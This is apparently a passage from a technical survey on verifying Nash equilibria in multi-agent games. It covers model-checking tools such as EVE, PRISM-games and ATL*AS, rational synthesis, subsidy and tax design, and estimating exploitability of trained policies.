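| EVE | LTL | deterministic, with memory, respond to actions | Nash | does φ hold in some, or in every, equilibrium? |
| PRALINE | highest payoff that recurs forever | deterministic, with memory, respond to states | Nash | finds equilibria and lists their payoffs |
| MCMAS | written in Strategy Logic | deterministic, memoryless | Nash, written as a formula | is the formula true? |
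| EAGLE | CTL | supplied by the user | Nash | is this profile an equilibrium? |
| PRISM-games | probability of an event, or expected reward | randomised | subgame-perfect Nash or correlated, sometimes approximate | finds one selected equilibrium |
| Uppaal add-on | probability of success within a limit | one setting from a finite list | symmetric, approximate Nash | finds one likely equilibrium |
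| ATL\*AS | LTL, for a coalition | deterministic, with memory | none | can this coalition enforce the goal? |

EVE is the only tool in the table with a direct command for "every equilibrium".

PRALINE implements a slightly more general form of Bouyer and colleagues' algorithm for agents that want to visit certain states infinitely often. Each state has a whole-number payoff for each agent, and an agent tries to maximise the highest payoff that recurs forever. The tool's download page, LSV's *PRALINE*, offers version 1.3 and two worked examples. In one example, two phones each choose a transmission power of 0, 1 or 2. More power improves a phone's own signal but uses more energy and disturbs the other phone. PRALINE lists two solutions, which give each phone a payoff of 94 or 110.

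The user can then play against a solution. In the better one, both phones use power 1. If phone 1 switches to power 2, its payoff rises to 131 for one step. Phone 2 then switches too, and both payoffs stay at 94, which is less than phone 1 received before it switched.

PRALINE's list can leave out equilibrium runs. In its other example, two users share a channel and each has enough energy for one transmission. The page lists a single Nash equilibrium, in which user 1 transmits first and each user gets a payoff of 1. The game is symmetric, so there must be another equilibrium with the same payoffs in which user 2 transmits first. Since one listed solution can stand for many runs, a designer cannot tell from the list whether a temporal property holds on all of them.

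EAGLE solves an easier problem than EVE. According to *A Tool for the Automated Verification of Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Games*, the user supplies the system, the agents' goals and their strategies, and EAGLE checks whether those strategies form a Nash equilibrium. The goals are written in CTL, a temporal logic that describes the tree of possible futures instead of a single run. Gutierrez and colleagues note that with CTL goals, checking a given set of strategies takes at most exponential time, while deciding whether any equilibrium exists is 2EXPTIME-hard.

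### Which equilibrium PRISM-games selects

PRISM-games extends the probabilistic model checker PRISM to games with several agents. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe its equilibrium queries, in which the user specifies the coalitions that act as players, an objective for each, the type of equilibrium (Nash or correlated), and a rule for choosing among equilibria. The rule either maximises the sum of the players' payoffs (social welfare) or minimises the difference between their payoffs (fairness). The user can also set a bound, and the query is then true if the sum of the payoffs in the selected equilibrium meets it.

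The query cannot include a separate property φ, so PRISM-games cannot directly solve E-Nash or A-Nash. The objectives are also simpler than LTL. A player can maximise an expected reward or the probability of reaching a state, perhaps before a deadline, but the query language cannot express GF d1, robot 1's goal in the corridor.

For games played once, a designer can still use the tool to find a worst case by adding a spectator who makes no choices and receives a large reward if the bad event happens. In the one-round corridor, the two pure equilibria each have a total payoff of 3 and no crashes, while the mixed equilibrium has a total payoff of 2 and a crash probability of 1/4. If the spectator gets 100 after a crash, the mixed equilibrium's total rises to 27 and the pure equilibria stay at 3, so the welfare rule selects this worst case.

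This trick can miss the worst case over several rounds because PRISM-games computes equilibria backwards. In each state, it chooses the best equilibrium under the selected rule, then treats that equilibrium's payoffs as fixed when it moves to earlier states. This leaves out equilibria in which agents punish a deviation by switching to a worse equilibrium later.

An invented game with two rounds shows the effect. In the first round, each of two robots may help the other, which lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. In the second, each chooses dock A or dock B. They get 3 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. The method works backwards and assigns each robot 3 for the second round, whatever happened in the first. Neither robot then has a reason to help, and the total is 6. But there is a subgame-perfect equilibrium with a total of 8, in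 which both robots help, then choose A if both helped and B if not. A robot that refuses to help gains 1 in the first round but loses 2 in the second. If the designer cared about something that happens only when the robots help each other, PRISM-games would not reveal that it can happen in equilibrium.

The query language also has a "min" option, which treats the payoffs as costs that the players want to keep low. This does not select the worst equilibrium of the original game. Kwiatkowska and colleagues point out that the resulting strategies need not be equilibria of that game.

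Among the tools with equilibrium queries, PRISM-games has the most recent updates. According to PRISM's news page, version 3.2 added correlated and fair equilibria in November 2023, and version 3.2.2 followed in January 2026. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* extends the tool to models in which the user knows only a range for each transition probability, such as a confidence interval from data. The extension adds a player called nature, which chooses probabilities within these ranges to minimise the agents' total payoff. It still selects one equilibrium, the robust equilibrium with the highest worst-case total payoff. A robust equilibrium may not exist, even if the game has an equilibrium for every fixed choice of probabilities.

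### Equilibria from simulation

Uppaal is a model checker for systems with clocks. Bulychev, David and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Nash Equilibrium in Wireless Ad Hoc Networks*, use it to simulate networks that are too complex for an exact check. Every node in the network runs the same program with an adjustable setting, and a node's payoff is the probability that it reaches its goal, for example sending a message within a time limit. Let U(p′, p) be the payoff of a node that uses setting p′ while all the others use p. The tool looks for a setting p with

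U(p, p) ≥ δ · U(p′, p) for every setting p′,

where δ is as large as possible. When δ = 1, p is a Nash equilibrium among the available settings. When δ = 0.95 and a node succeeds with probability 0.57, it could reach at most 0.60 by switching.

The tool begins its search by estimating the payoffs from random runs and picking the most promising setting. It then simulates again and computes the largest δ that the data support at a chosen significance level, such as 5%. In a test with 100 settings, about 100,000 simulations gave an estimate close to the true value. For IEEE 802.15.4, a standard protocol for low-power wireless devices, the tool found only one equilibrium setting, in which every node always transmits.

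This approach can handle continuous time and energy use together, which none of the exact tools for equilibria above can do. But it considers only profiles in which all nodes use the same setting, and only deviations to another setting on the list. It also gives statistical confidence instead of a proof. It can reveal a bad equilibrium but cannot rule one out.

### Newer tools for coalitions

MCMAS remains in use, and *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Multiagent Systems* (2026) counts it among the practical model checkers. It supports a version of ATL for agents with partial observation and no memory, but not the corresponding version of ATL\*. According to the paper, this may be because ATL\* is much harder to check in that setting. *A Model Checker for Natural Strategic Ability* (2024) extends VITAMIN, an open-source model checker for multi-agent systems, with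 a logic about what agents can achieve with simple strategies. Like ATL, this logic is about what a coalition can force, whatever the other agents want.

The largest gain in speed has come from ATL\*AS, which Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli (2025) present as the first tool made for full ATL\*. They compared it with a version of MCMAS on a scheduling problem in which processes compete for a shared resource. With two processes, MCMAS was faster, taking 0.15 seconds against 0.94 for ATL\*AS. With six processes and 257 states, ATL\*AS took 21 seconds and MCMAS took about 17 hours.

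For runs that end after finitely many steps, ATL\*AS can handle far larger models. In one example, an attacker faces two defenders on a network of five servers. The defenders share a budget, and the example compares four rules for how they may react to suspicious signs. The tool found the smallest budget with which they can keep a particular server from staying compromised, which was 10 units under the best rule and 14 under the two worst. Checks of what the attacker could enforce took less than an hour even on models with over a million states, whereas EVE's A-Nash check had timed out on a game with 128 states.

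The comparison is loose, because ATL\*AS solves a simpler problem and the larger models have finite runs. But EVE could adopt some of its methods. ATL\*AS stores sets of states as compact formulas instead of listing them, and it translates LTL into parity automata with a newer program that produces smaller automata. The second method would apply to the step that takes up most of EVE's running time.

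ATL\*AS can also settle some questions about rational agents as it stands, if the designer uses the core instead of Nash equilibrium. In the corridor game with yes-or-no goals, a crash makes both robots miss their goals. A profile with a crash therefore cannot be in the core if the two robots together can enforce both goals, which is the formula

⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩ (GF d1 ∧ GF d2).

A single "yes" from the tool thus shows that safety holds throughout the core. With more agents, the designer has to check a formula for each coalition that might deviate, and each added agent doubles the number of coalitions.

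## Changing a system so that the property holds in every equilibrium

When an A-Nash check fails, its counterexample gives a strategy for each agent. For the safety property G ¬c in the corridor game, the counterexample could be the profile in which both robots always go. They crash, and the profile is an equilibrium because neither robot has any deliveries to lose. A designer who builds one of the robots can give it a program that leaves the other with deliveries to lose. If the designer builds neither, it may be possible to pay or charge the robots so that a crash leaves them worse off.

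### Designing one agent

Rational synthesis is the search for a program for one agent, the Leader, when the other agents are rational. *The complexity of rational synthesis for concurrent games* (Condurache, Oualhadj and Troquard, 2017) distinguishes two versions. Both use Leader-fixed equilibria, in which no agent other than the Leader can gain by changing its own strategy.

- Cooperative rational synthesis: is there a Leader-fixed equilibrium that satisfies φ?
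- Non-cooperative rational synthesis: does the Leader have a strategy such that *every* Leader-fixed equilibrium containing it satisfies φ?

In the cooperative version, the designer proposes a strategy to every agent and relies on the agents to follow it. Fisman and colleagues defend this assumption with the example of a technical standard, such as one from the IEEE. A programmer who implements the standard expects other programs to implement it too and, if the standard is an equilibrium, has no incentive to depart from it. Koide, Takata and Seki (2024), in *Non-Cooperative Rational Synthesis Problem for Probabilistic Strategies*, call the cooperative version optimistic, because a real system can rarely suggest strategies to the agents around it.

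The corridor game shows how little cooperative synthesis can guarantee. Suppose the designer builds agent 1 and wants it to deliver infinitely often without a crash, G ¬c ∧ GF d1. In one cooperative solution, agent 1 always goes and agent 2 always waits. Agent 2 can never deliver against this program, so it gains nothing by deviating, but it also loses nothing by going and causing a crash. Non-cooperative synthesis therefore rejects this program. It accepts the one that goes in odd rounds and waits in even rounds, because agent 2 can then deliver infinitely often and would lose that by crashing.

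For some properties, only the cooperative version has a solution. Suppose the designer wants FG d1, so that agent 1 eventually delivers in every round. The same plan achieves this if agent 2 follows it. But no program for agent 1 achieves it against every rational response:

- If agent 2 can deliver infinitely often against the program, every rational response does so, and FG d1 fails.
- If agent 2 cannot, every response is rational, including always going, against which agent 1 never delivers.

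The non-cooperative version is also usually harder to solve, since an algorithm has to find a program and then rule out every bad response to it. The table gives results for Nash equilibria in concurrent games:

| Goals | Cooperative | Non-cooperative |
|--|--|--|
| visit a set of states infinitely often | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
| reach a set, stay inside one, or stay inside one from some point on | in NP | PSPACE-complete |
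| any condition on which states recur forever | in PSPACE | in EXPTIME |
| LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |

For the goals in the first two rows, Condurache and colleagues solve the non-cooperative version in polynomial time when the number of agents is fixed. Their algorithm turns the problem into a game between two players, Eve and Adam. Eve chooses the Leader's actions, and Adam chooses everyone else's. Eve may also claim that some agent would do better with a different action, and Adam can test this by letting that agent deviate. Eve wins if the run satisfies φ or if some agent could have gained by deviating from it.

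*The Non-Cooperative Rational Synthesis Problem for Subgame Perfect Equilibria and ω-regular Objectives* (Bruyère, Raskin and colleagues, 2024) solves the non-cooperative version for subgame-perfect responses in turn-based games. With parity goals, its algorithm takes time exponential in the size of the graph and doubly exponential in the number of agents. The cooperative version is only NP-complete. In the paper's construction, one player proposes the Leader's moves, a second looks for a response that violates φ, and a third tries to show that this response is not subgame-perfect. The first player must not see how the other two explore deviations, since it could otherwise adapt the Leader's program to each argument instead of committing to one program. For a fixed number of agents, the non-cooperative problem is in EXPTIME, and it takes polynomial time if every agent only has to reach a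 set of states.

Randomised strategies make the problem harder, because even a memoryless agent has infinitely many ways to randomise. Koide and colleagues express the problem as a statement about real numbers, which gives a triply exponential algorithm for memoryless strategies. If the agents are deterministic and remember only a limited number of recent states, the problem is in EXPTIME. A variant is undecidable even for deterministic finite-state strategies.

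As these papers define it, the non-cooperative version also allows vacuous solutions, where the property holds in every equilibrium because there are none. For example, if strategies are deterministic and the Leader can start a bit-matching game between two other agents, starting it counts as a solution for every φ. A designer should therefore check that the chosen program leaves the other agents at least one equilibrium.

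### Subsidies within a budget

In *Equilibrium Design for Concurrent Games* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2021), the agents have mean-payoff goals, and the designer can only raise their rewards, not reprogram the agents or change the rules of the game. A subsidy scheme κ adds a whole number κᵢ(s) ≥ 0 to agent i's reward in state s. The total added over all agents and states must not exceed a budget β. In *weak implementation*, some equilibrium of the changed game must satisfy φ. In *strong implementation*, every equilibrium must satisfy φ, and at least one must exist so that the condition is not met vacuously.

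Suppose each robot in the corridor gets a reward of 1 in every round in which it delivers and 0 otherwise. Both always going is an equilibrium, so strong implementation of G ¬c fails with a budget of 0. A budget of 1 is enough. The designer spends it on agent 1 in state d2, so that agent 1 also earns 1 whenever agent 2 delivers:

| State | Agent 1's reward | Agent 2's reward |
|--|--|--|
| idle | 0 | 0 |
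| d1 | 1 | 0 |
| d2 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 0 |

In d2, agent 1's original reward is 0, and the subsidy adds 1.

Whatever strategy agent 2 follows, agent 1 can now do the opposite in every round, going when agent 2 waits and waiting when agent 2 goes. One of them then delivers in every round, and agent 1 earns an average of 1. A crash would give it 0, so no equilibrium contains a crash. Taking turns is still an equilibrium, so the property does not hold merely because there are no equilibria.

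The cooperation property still fails. If agent 2 always goes and agent 1 always waits, both earn the maximum of 1, and agent 1 never delivers. The budget also understates what the designer pays, because it counts the subsidy only once, but agent 1 collects it in every round that ends in d2.

Removing every bad equilibrium (strong implementation) can be harder than obtaining a good one (weak implementation). For GR(1) properties, weak implementation is NP-complete, while strong implementation is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, the class of problems an NP algorithm can solve with access to an NP solver. The algorithm for strong implementation guesses a scheme and then uses the solver to check whether any bad equilibrium remains. For LTL properties, both versions are PSPACE-complete because checking the formula dominates the complexity.

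Subsidies of this kind affect only long-run averages. *Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which two robots shuttle between opposite corners of a small grid. Each trip takes two moves, at a cost of 1 per move, and earns a reward of 3 on arrival, for an average of 1/2 per move. Each robot has two equally short routes, and in some equilibria they keep meeting on the same square. Giving each robot an extra reward of 1 for arriving by an assigned route raises its average on that route to 1, so in every equilibrium each robot eventually keeps to its own route. The robots may still meet finitely many times before then, since those meetings do not change the average. The corridor subsidy avoids this problem only because a crash there is permanent.

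### Taxes on agents with goals

*Incentive Engineering for Concurrent Games* (Hyland, Gutierrez and Wooldridge, 2023) studies agents that put an LTL goal first and minimise their average costs second. The designer can tax actions in particular states, but no tax, however high, can make an agent give up its goal.

In the original corridor game, taxing each robot 1 per round after a crash makes it prefer delivering forever to starving, and starving to crashing. These are exactly the graded preferences under which safety passed A-Nash.

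However, no fixed tax that depends only on the state can secure cooperation. Suppose agent 2 always goes, while agent 1 waits but threatens to go forever if agent 2 ever waits. This is an equilibrium because agent 2 would lose its goal by deviating, and agent 1 would only cause a crash. To remove it, the taxes must make agent 1 prefer crashing to starving. Removing the equilibrium with the roles swapped requires the same of agent 2. But if both agents prefer crashing to starving, it is an equilibrium for both to always go.

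A dynamic tax, which can depend on the history, does better. Let the tax rule remember which robot delivered last:

- Before a crash, both robots pay 1 in every round except when a robot makes the first delivery or delivers after the other one did.
- After a crash, the robot that delivered last pays 1 per round forever and the other pays nothing. If neither had delivered, both pay.

Each robot now has a strategy that secures either its goal or a cost of 0. It goes whenever the other robot waits, and it usually waits when the other goes. But if the other robot goes after also making the last delivery, it goes too, causing a crash that is charged to the other. If no crash occurs, it makes a delivery after every delivery by the other robot, so it reaches its goal. On any run where a robot misses its goal, at least one robot that misses its goal has an average cost of 1 and could gain by switching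 to this strategy. Both robots therefore deliver forever in every equilibrium, and taking turns is an equilibrium.

Hyland and colleagues prove that dynamic taxes can achieve more than static ones. They also show that taxes can remove a finite set of equilibria exactly when two conditions hold. First, from each equilibrium in the set, some agent must be able to deviate in a way that visibly changes the run and keeps every goal the agent had achieved. Second, the designer must be able to choose these deviations so that no cycle of them involves only one agent, because no agent can prefer each run in a cycle to the one before.

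Taxes cannot create an equilibrium that would not exist if all costs were zero. Deciding whether taxes can produce at least one equilibrium that satisfies φ therefore reduces to ordinary E-Nash and is 2EXPTIME-complete. Deciding whether taxes can make φ hold in every equilibrium is 2EXPTIME-hard, and Hyland and colleagues leave the upper bound open.

A later framework, *Incentive Design for Rational Agents* (Hyland, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2024), allows goals that agents can satisfy to different degrees. In its main example, two firms share a river. In each round, a firm earns 0.2 if it treats its waste water and 0.4 if it discharges it untreated, and the river stays clean as long as one of them treats. To keep the river clean, a static tax must make the same firm treat its waste every round or make both do so. A dynamic tax can make the firms take turns, so that each earns 0.3 per round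 on average, compared with 0.2 if both always treat. This gain doesn't count towards the firms' goals in the example, which depend on each firm's worst round.

When the set of possible incentives is finite, finding a static incentive scheme is 2EXPTIME-complete and finding a dynamic one is in 3EXPTIME, whether φ must hold in some equilibrium or in every equilibrium. *Synthesis of Reward Machines for Multi-Agent Equilibrium Design (Full Version)* (Najib and Perelli, 2024) studies history-dependent rewards for agents with mean-payoff goals, where the designer wants to raise its own average payoff by more than a given amount.

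### What the designer must control

Cooperative synthesis requires the least control over the rules but the most influence over other developers, who must adopt the strategies proposed to them. Non-cooperative synthesis requires control of only one agent. The designer must commit to that agent's program, and the other agents must respond to the program it actually runs. If agent 2 wrongly expects agent 1 to wait in an odd round, agent 2 may go in that round and crash, even though it is pursuing its own goal.

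A designer can use incentives without access to any agent's program, but needs enough power over the environment to observe the relevant events and deliver rewards or charges that the agents care about. *A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Hyland, 2026) gives the example of an authority that schedules the traffic lights at an intersection but does not build the autonomous vehicles that use it. Gutierrez and colleagues also assume that the designer knows the whole game, including every agent's existing rewards. In the subsidised corridor, a designer who did not know that agent 1 gained 5 per round from a crash would wrongly conclude that a subsidy of 1 was enough.

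Hyland, Mittelmann and colleagues model the incentive designer as an extra player whose actions are the possible incentives. A dynamic scheme is then a strategy for that player, and making φ hold in every equilibrium becomes non-cooperative synthesis with the designer as Leader. A tax authority must therefore commit to its rule, just as the builder of an agent must commit to the agent's program. Neither can observe or tax a threat that an agent never carries out, because the designer sees only the run, not the agents' strategies.

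## Checking whether trained policies are in equilibrium

Suppose a developer has trained both corridor robots and they have learned to take turns. A-Nash for the safety property G ¬c still gives "no", because there is also an equilibrium in which both robots always go. But the developer may only want to know about the two policies (the usual machine learning word for strategies) it has. It then has to check whether the run of these policies satisfies the property and whether either robot could do better by changing only its own policy, and taking turns passes both checks.

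A profile can pass either check and fail the other. Two robots that always wait never crash, but they aren't in equilibrium because either could gain by going. If both always go, they crash, but they are in equilibrium because neither could gain by waiting. If nobody will change the policies after deployment, the developer only needs to check the property. The equilibrium check matters when the robots have different owners who may retrain or replace them, because it shows whether any owner could gain by doing so.

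### One profile instead of all equilibria

A-Nash has to consider infinitely many profiles. To check a single profile, an algorithm fixes the policies of all agents except i, which makes them part of agent i's environment. Agent i then faces an ordinary planning problem with one decision-maker. For games of limited length, Adalat and colleagues write the best success probability that agent i can achieve from state x as

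Bᵢ(x) = max over aᵢ of Σ σ₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | x) · P(x′ | x, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) · Bᵢ(x′),

where the sum runs over the other agents' actions a₋ᵢ and the next states x′. The state x includes the time and the progress of every agent's goal. At the end of the game, Bᵢ is 1 if agent i's goal holds and 0 if it doesn't, and the algorithm works backwards from there. The profile is an equilibrium if no agent's best probability at the start exceeds the one it already has. The algorithm doesn't have to work out how the others could punish a deviation, because their fixed policies determine how they react.

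Brice and colleagues call this the checking problem and solve it for infinite runs in turn-based games. They compare two copies of the game, one of which lets a single agent deviate. If the finite-state machine that describes the strategies leaves some choices open, as a protocol does, every strategy profile it allows must be an equilibrium. For subgame-perfect equilibria, the comparison may also start after a history that the machine would never produce, which reveals threats that an agent would prefer not to carry out.

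The two versions can give different answers. In one of their examples, player 1 either stays in state a or moves to b. At b, player 2 either stays, which gives each player an average payoff of 1, or moves to c forever, which gives each player 0. Suppose player 1 always stays in a, and player 2 would respond to a move by staying in b once and then going to c. This is a Nash equilibrium, because player 1 gains nothing by moving. But once play has reached b, player 2 would gain 1 by staying there forever, so the profile is not subgame-perfect.

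With parity goals, the checking problem takes polynomial time for both concepts, even when the machine leaves choices open, but deciding whether every rational response to a Leader's program is acceptable is coNP-complete. Energy goals are an exception, since checking a machine with open choices is already coNP-complete for them.

These algorithms need a finite model of the game and of each policy, but often neither is available for trained agents. A neural network with memory stores a vector of real numbers, and the developer may have only a simulator, without explicit transition probabilities. Researchers therefore usually estimate how far a trained profile is from equilibrium.

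### Exploitability

The standard measure of this distance is exploitability, the largest gain that any single agent could get by leaving the profile:

Exploit(σ) = maxᵢ sup over σ′ᵢ of [uᵢ(σ₋ᵢ, σ′ᵢ) − uᵢ(σ)].

A profile is an ε-equilibrium exactly when its exploitability is at most ε. A related measure, NashConv, adds up each agent's largest gain from deviating instead of taking the maximum. If two agents could each gain at most 0.03, NashConv is 0.06, but the profile is a 0.05-equilibrium.

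To estimate exploitability, researchers usually freeze the policies of all agents but one and train the remaining agent to do as well as it can. The trained policy is one possible deviation, so its true gain can't exceed the exploitability. That gain may be much smaller than the exploitability, because training can miss better deviations.

An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Agent 2 opens a gate only after agent 1 has made a particular sequence of 20 left-or-right moves. Agent 1 gets a reward of 1 for going through the gate, but its trained policy never does. The exploitability is 1, because a policy that plays the right sequence always succeeds. A learner that explores at random has about a one-in-a-million chance of finding the sequence in each episode, and about a 1% chance of finding it within 10,000 episodes. A search of that length would therefore almost certainly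 find a gain of 0.

A clear improvement therefore proves that a profile is not an equilibrium, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is. An apparent improvement still needs confirmation, because the gain is usually estimated as the difference between two averages over a limited number of episodes. Adalat and colleagues point out that noise can inflate this estimate, so it isn't a statistical lower bound on exploitability.

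An upper bound on what an agent can gain by deviating requires a different argument. The simplest applies when every agent already succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε. Because no probability can exceed 1, no agent can gain more than ε, so the profile is an ε-equilibrium. This bound is useless when the agents' goals conflict, and the check then has to account for every possible deviation.

### Adding punishments to trained policies

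In *Specification-Guided Learning of Nash Equilibria with High Social Welfare* (2022), Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues obtain such an upper bound by adding punishments to policies that agents learned cooperatively. They test their method on cars at an intersection. In each step, a car either stays still or tries to move forward, and an attempt to move succeeds 95% of the time.

The method first trains joint policies for different groups of cars and ranks them by the average probability that a car achieves its goal. It then checks each joint policy in turn:

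1. It estimates the transition probabilities by trying every joint action many times in each state it reaches.
2. For each car j, it solves a game in the estimated model between j and all the other cars together. The others follow the joint policy until j leaves it, and then try to make j fail.
3. The solution gives the highest success probability that j can secure against the best punishment. If this exceeds j's current probability by at most ε − δ for every car, where δ allows for estimation error, the method accepts the policy and adds the punishments to it.

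Any profile the method returns is an ε-equilibrium with a probability that the user chooses in advance. The method can guarantee this because it first estimates the whole reachable game, whereas a trained best response explores only some deviations and offers no such guarantee. Estimating the game requires a simulator that can restart from any state it has visited. The bound on the number of samples grows with the cube of the number of states and the fourth power of the game's length. It is also proportional to the number of joint actions, which doubles with each added car.

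The check can reject even the best cooperative plan. In one task with four cars, the blue, green and orange cars travel west in single file, with blue in front, and the black car travels south. The goal of each westbound car is to cross before black, and blue also has to stay a car length ahead of the other two. Black's goal is to cross before green and orange. In the best cooperative plan, black stays put and the other three succeed. But black can achieve its goal by moving into the gap behind blue, and the others can't prevent it. The method therefore rejects this plan and selects an equilibrium in which blue and black succeed.

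Jothimurugan and colleagues compared the method with two others on five tasks, with ten runs each. One estimates the game and then computes equilibria backwards, and the other trains all the cars in parallel by Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method. In each pair of numbers below, the first is the average success probability of the cars, and the second is the largest gain that a retrained car achieved:

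| Task | Cars | With punishments | Backward computation | Parallel Q-learning |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| 1 | 3 | 0.33, 0.00 | 0.32, 0.00 | 0.18, 0.51 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.55, 0.01 | 0.04, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.20 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.49, 0.00 | 0.45, 0.00 | 0.11, 0.22 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.90, 0.00 | 0.98, 0.00 | 0.23, 0.39 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.58, 0.00 | 0.05, 0.01 | timed out |

The gains come from training a single car by Q-learning, so they have the weakness described above. The gains of 0.20 to 0.51 are strong evidence that parallel Q-learning did not reach an equilibrium. The zeros alone would be weak evidence of an equilibrium, but the estimated model supports them for the first two methods. The five-car task took 62 million simulation steps, compared with about 2 million for the three-car tasks.

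With two or more punishing cars, the guarantee assumes that they share a random signal, unless the best punishment happens not to need one. This is because the calculation treats the punishers as one player, who can randomise over joint actions. Real cars might have to randomise independently, which can be less effective. For example, suppose a deviator picks left or right, and two punishers each play 0 or 1. Left fails only if both punishers play 0, and right fails only if both play 1. If the punishers use a shared coin to choose between both playing 0 and both playing 1, the deviator succeeds with probability 1/2. If they randomise independently, they can't get this probability below 3/4.

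The method also gives no information about equilibria that it does not examine. Task 2 is the same as the four-car task above, except that the blue car no longer has to keep its distance. Three cars could then succeed in an equilibrium if the blue car waited in the intersection for the two behind it. The method never examines this plan, and finds an equilibrium in which only two cars succeed.

### Confidence bounds in eight games

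Adalat and colleagues train agents without estimating a model. Each agent's goal is an LTL formula about a finite episode, such as "reach the target and never collide". They translate each formula into a finite automaton that reads the episode and gives a reward of 1 at the end if the goal holds and 0 otherwise. An agent's expected reward therefore equals its probability of achieving its goal.

This equality can fail during training if the learner discounts later rewards. In some of the games, each step reduces the value of a reward by 1%, so a success after 100 steps counts only 0.37 times as much as an immediate one. If episodes can end early, a policy that succeeds 60% of the time after 10 steps would score 0.54, while one that succeeds 90% of the time after 100 steps would score 0.33. Training would then favour the less reliable policy, although the equilibrium check uses undiscounted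 probabilities.

After training, they run the fixed policies for n new episodes and record the fraction p̂ in which a goal holds. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true success probability is within

√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

of p̂. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, this margin is 0.043. To make the bounds hold for all m agents at once, they replace δ with δ/m, which gives a margin of 0.047 for two agents. These bounds don't depend on how the agents learned, but they are loose for rare events. After 1,000 episodes without a crash, this formula allows a crash probability of up to 4.3%, while an exact calculation for zero observed crashes gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.3%.

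The eight games include four in which a guard tries to keep intruders from a target or to catch them. In the other four, agents collect coins, coordinate on a hunt, harvest apples or compete for territory. For each game, Adalat and colleagues selected the learning method that gave any one agent the highest success rate. The table shows averages over five training runs:

| Game | Success probability of each agent | Sum of gains found |
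|--|--|--|
| Guard the target, 2 agents | 0.979, 0.020 | 0.000 |
| Catch the intruder, 2 agents | 0.000, 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Guard the target, 3 agents | 0.011, 0.975, 0.975 | 0.008 |
| Catch the intruders, 3 agents | 0.030, 0.969, 0.969 | 0.002 |
| Coins | 0.507, 0.503 | 0.044 |
| Stag hunt | 1.000, 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Apple harvest | 0.817, 0.608, 0.001, 0.005 | 0.206 |
| Territory | 0.923, 0.054 | 0.031 |

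The first four rows list the guard first. The last column estimates NashConv, the sum of the agents' gains from changing policy alone. Adalat and colleagues obtained it by training one agent further at a time while the others stayed fixed. They aimed for 0.05-equilibria, and the sum is below 0.05 in seven of the eight games. However, they state that these small scores do not establish stability. The extra training was short enough that it could have missed better policies. Each agent trained for another 1,536 steps, which is six full-length episodes in the coins game but only about one and a half in the apple harvest. They then measured the gains in these games over 32 episodes. At 95% confidence, the margin of error is 0.52 with two agents and 0.56 with four, more than ten times the 0.05 tolerance.

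One of the zeros is almost certainly wrong, because the search missed a profitable deviation in the two-agent game where the guard tries to catch the intruder. Adalat and colleagues separately computed a minimax success probability of about 0.130 for the guard, so a guard that can use any strategy can achieve at least this probability against any fixed intruder policy. The guard's trained policy has an estimated success probability of 0.000, with an upper confidence bound of 0.047. The guard could therefore gain at least 0.08 by switching, and probably about 0.13, which means the trained profile is not a 0.05-equilibrium.

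In the stag hunt, by contrast, the confidence bounds certify a 0.05-equilibrium without any search. Both agents share a goal, and each succeeds with probability at least 0.953, so neither can gain more than 0.047 by deviating. The other seven games each have an agent with a much lower success rate, so this argument doesn't apply to them.

None of this answers A-Nash. Adalat and colleagues note that proving that no equilibrium meets an agent's required success probability may require ruling out every equilibrium, which they place outside the scope of model-free learning. They do establish one such result, but by calculation. In the game above, the guard had to succeed with probability at least 0.3. The intruder can hold the guard's success probability to 0.130, so if the guard succeeded with probability above 0.180, the intruder could gain more than 0.05 by changing its policy. Therefore,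 no 0.05-equilibrium can meet the guard's requirement.

### Testing a few agents in a large population

Retraining every agent separately takes a lot of compute in large populations. *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL* (Seier, Kaplowitz and colleagues, 2026) trains up to 1,000 agents to guess a hidden binary value while they observe their neighbours' guesses. Some agents also receive a noisy private signal. In each of 20 rounds, an agent guesses 0 or 1 or says nothing. Its reward is α times a score for accuracy plus (1 − α) times a score for agreeing with its neighbours. Each score is 0.1 for a match, −0.2 for a mismatch and 0 for silence.

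To test for a Nash equilibrium, Seier and colleagues chose three agents at random and retrained each from scratch in a separate test, while the rest of the population stayed fixed. Their average reward rose by up to 20%, with the largest gains when α was high and accuracy mattered most. The researchers conclude that the population had not fully converged to a Nash equilibrium, although its policies had stopped changing much during training.

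Testing three agents is enough to show that the policies are not in equilibrium, since a single profitable deviation rules one out. Three are too few to measure exploitability, because it depends on the agent with the most to gain, which may not have been tested. If none of the three had gained anything, that would have been only weak evidence about the rest.

Seier and colleagues argue that the result does not invalidate their model, because the model is meant to represent how people form opinions, and researchers dispute whether Nash equilibrium predicts human behaviour well. This is a reasonable defence, but a designer who had proved a property for every exact equilibrium of this game could not apply the proof to the trained population.

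### What formal verification can prove about neural policies

Sampling can only bound the probability of a crash, but formal verification can sometimes prove that fixed neural policies will never cause one. In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) check LTL properties of systems with several neural agents, which may have memory and see only part of their environment. Each joint action can lead to several possible next states, and a proof covers all of them, starting from every permitted initial state.

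Their method works for systems made of linear pieces. This includes networks with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. They can approximate other systems by linear pieces as closely as they like. If a property concerns only a fixed number of steps, an algorithm can always decide it. Without such a limit, the problem is undecidable in general, so they use methods that succeed only in some cases:

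- To refute a property, the verifier can look for a run that violates it and consists of a finite opening followed by a loop.
- To prove that a system is always safe, it can look for an inductive invariant, a set of safe states that contains all the initial states and that no step can leave.

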